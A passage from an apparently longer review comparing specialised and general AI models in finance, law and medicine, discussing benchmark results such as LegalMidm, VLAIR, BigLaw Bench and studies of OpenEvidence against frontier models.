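| Choose several answers | 14.6 | 27.0 | 11.2 |
| Questions about tables | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| Open questions | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.56 |

The smaller set raised accuracy on choice questions by about 12 points and barely changed the other two scores. Hao and colleagues infer that such training improves recall of facts more than reasoning. The larger set lowered all four scores, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Both results come from Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might already know the facts that Llama3-8B learned.

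In BizCompass, models that were better at fixing real software bugs tended to do better on the knowledge questions, but on the applied tasks the advantage levelled off once a model could fix about 60% of the bugs. Scores on a mathematics contest were only weakly related to scores on the applied tasks, much as in the SimBench study of simulating people. The leading model also depended on the kind of output. On tasks with fixed answers, the best GPT model scored 79.9% and the best Claude model 75.5%. On writing tasks scored by a program against a reference text, Claude led by 30.7 to 24.3.

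### Law

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, report no significant link between legal skill and general reasoning, which would count against rank transfer. They gave six models 1,000 practice questions for the American bar exam, in seven areas of law, and 240 items from psychological tests of rational thinking. In one item, 80% of young adults are married, depression is three times as common among single people, and the question is what share of the depressed are single. The tempting answer is 75%. The correct one takes into account how few people are single:

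(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43%

The researchers then calculated a separate correlation for each model and got values between −0.11 and 0.29. But each correlation only compares results from the same model, so it can't show whether models that reason better are also better at law.

The published p-values also imply that each correlation was based on only seven data points per model, perhaps one for each area of law. The paper doesn't explain how each point was paired with a rationality score. With so few points, even the highest correlation, 0.29, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

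The paper does give each model's average on both tests, which allows the comparison between models.

| Model | Law | Rational thinking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude 2 | 59.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 | 55.6 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral | 36.5 | 31.8 |

Across the study's six models, general reasoning scores and bar question scores correlate at 0.83. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.98, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. The scores suggest that models better at general reasoning were also better at bar questions, as one would expect from the general factor across benchmarks.

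#### A Korean model built around legal services

In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) chose six tasks after looking at 20 legal AI services in South Korea and the United States and consulting two practising lawyers. They compared their model, which has about 11 billion parameters, with general models of 27 to 70 billion. GPT-4o graded the written answers out of 10.

| Task | LegalMidm | Best general model |
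|---|---|---|
| Draft a complaint | 7.42 | 7.54 |
| Summarise | 8.62 | 8.64 |
| Draft a petition | 8.27 | 7.91 |
| Answer an open question | 6.10 | 6.49 |
| Answer a question about a document | 8.94 | 9.07 |
| Multiple choice | 65% | 45% |

LegalMidm was far ahead on multiple choice, but it led on only one of the five writing tasks. Its average writing grade was 7.87, against 7.80 for the best general model. Its lead was much larger on word overlap with the reference answers, at 41.1 against 30.6. The 100 test questions for each task came from the same collections as the training data, so the model had probably learned how these lawyers phrase things. That is useful to a law firm with a house style, but it isn't better legal judgement.

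The table doesn't show how much domain training adds, because it leaves out the model LegalMidm was built on. It also omits the strongest general models. In the other LegalMidm experiments, training that included general Korean material gave better legal results on average than training on legal material alone. In the EURO-5K study of EU law, legal training added almost nothing.

#### General models against legal products

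*VLAIR* (2025), by the company Vals AI, compared a group of lawyers with four finished AI products on 200 questions about US law of the kind that comes up in private practice. Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, specialise in law, and the fourth was ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, Midpage 79%, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, and Counsel Stack 81%. The standard error on 200 questions is almost 3 points, so the differences between the four products are too small to rank them. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products' overall scores were within four points of each other.

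The tie is weak evidence about the whole market. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key companies stayed out, and at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published. A company that had clearly beaten ChatGPT would have had good reason to publish.

A year earlier, specialised products probably did have an advantage. The Stanford institute HAI reported in 2024 that general chatbots had invented information in 58% to 82% of legal queries, while legal research products did so in at least one in six. The two figures come from separate studies with different questions, so the gap is approximate.

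Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has recorded the same change on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), Harvey's models did much better than public ones. By 2025, according to Harvey, seven general models beat that original system once engineers had fitted them into Harvey's software. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that unmodified general models' scores rose from about 60% for GPT-4o and its contemporaries to about 90% for GPT-5 and its contemporaries. These figures are more believable because they go against Harvey's interest in showing that specialised models are worth paying for.

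Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes how Harvey then worked with a data company to collect harder questions about US case law that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey chose the questions because the models failed them, so they don't show how often general models fail. The project shows that Harvey now expects its advantage to come from software that carries out research in several steps and from data that isn't public.

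### Medicine

In medicine, a general model overtook specialised ones early, at least in exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used prompting alone to improve GPT-4's answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, software found similar solved questions and added them to the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then answered several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most frequent answer was used as the final one. It got more than 90% right, ahead of Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had tuned for medicine.

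This showed that a company could beat the best medical model of the time without changing a general model's parameters, but not that a general model was enough on its own, because prompting with solved questions is a form of adaptation.

Doctors now use products built for them, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, general models did better than such products. The journal *Nature Medicine* later published the study. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores:

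| System | Licensing exam | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% |

HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations, which graders mark against a list of criteria. OpenAI made the benchmark, and OpenAI's model came first. The general models also outperformed the clinical products on real questions from doctors. The clinical products did about as well on those questions as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results, according to Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

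In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers accepts that frontier models may well score highly on standard benchmarks but finds the design and conclusions of the first version fundamentally flawed. Spichak, reporting on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, adds that independent evaluations are scarce and that there is little real-world data on whether either kind of model improves patients' health.

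#### The opposite result with doctors as judges

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, came to the opposite conclusion. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 practising US doctors compare the answers two at a time, each in the doctor's own specialty and without knowing which system had written them. For each system they calculated

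win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

which runs from −100% to 100%. Ties count in the denominator only.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

OpenEvidence had some advantages. The questions came from its own users, and it generated and emailed the surveys. About half of the judges had an OpenEvidence account, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. These advantages don't fully explain the result, because OpenEvidence also led among judges without an account and on 187 questions from HealthBench.

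The two studies found opposite winners on HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues scored answers against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked specialists which answer they preferred. The systems had also changed between the studies, so the grading method can't fully explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues had the general models judge the same answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own. The models mostly agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. An automatic judge would therefore have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing between general models.

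Neither study measures what medical training adds to a model, because OpenEvidence differs from its rivals in its model, its sources and the way it presents answers. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for doctors. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), one evaluation found that clinical agent systems, which add software around a model, were slightly more accurate than plain models but used more than ten times as many tokens.

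#### Models with medical training

The evidence on medical fine-tuning is mixed. *HIVMedQA* (2025) tested models on questions about HIV care. Google's MedGemma often came second, but the other medically tuned models did no better than general ones, and larger models didn't consistently beat smaller ones. The paper suggests that training on narrow medical text can weaken the broad language skills a model needs for ambiguous cases. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) likewise finds no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in everyday practice. However, continued pretraining did teach general models more German medicine in the study by Doll and colleagues, so medical training can add value.

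Whether these systems are good enough depends on whom they would replace. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites a review of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, but found that AI did worse than expert doctors. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Such a review also includes many systems older than today's models, so it may understate what current ones can do.

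### Public knowledge and exam questions

The professions may differ because of how much of their knowledge is public and how closely their tasks resemble exam questions. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

General models learn from public text, and their developers have long used exam questions to measure progress. Domain training should therefore add least where the knowledge is published and the task looks like an exam. Gemini scored 97.4% on the US medical licensing exam, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Training should add most where a company's own rules or records determine the answer, such as when a shop judges whether a product matches a search. Finding errors in financial documents partly fits this description. The documents are public, but a model also has to sort each error into one of 15 categories defined by He and colleagues, and training on those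 categories helped.

Law seems to fall in between. Statutes and many court decisions are public, and general models caught up quickly on Harvey's test, though Harvey now turns to non-public data for the hardest questions. Korean law is public too, yet LegalMidm leads on multiple choice. Korean law is probably a very small part of general models' training data, so performance may depend on how often the material appears in training.

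BizCompass fits the explanation badly. Its choice questions draw on published research and resemble an exam, so financial training should have helped least on them, but they were the only questions where it clearly helped. Llama3-8B is small, and small models retain less of their training data, so it may have had more basic facts left to learn. If so, the value of domain training depends on the size of the model as well as on the profession. OpenEvidence's success with doctors also fits badly, since much medical research is published. Its advantage may come from finding and presenting the right sources rather than from greater medical knowledge.

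Researchers could test the explanation in each profession with the three-copy comparison suggested for shopping data, using equal amounts of text. Each test would need both exam-style questions and open tasks, some answerable from public sources and others only from an organisation's own rules. If the explanation is right, the gains should be largest on the tasks that depend on private rules, whichever profession they come from. Repeating the experiment with a much larger model would show whether BizCompass's result was due to the size of Llama3-8B.
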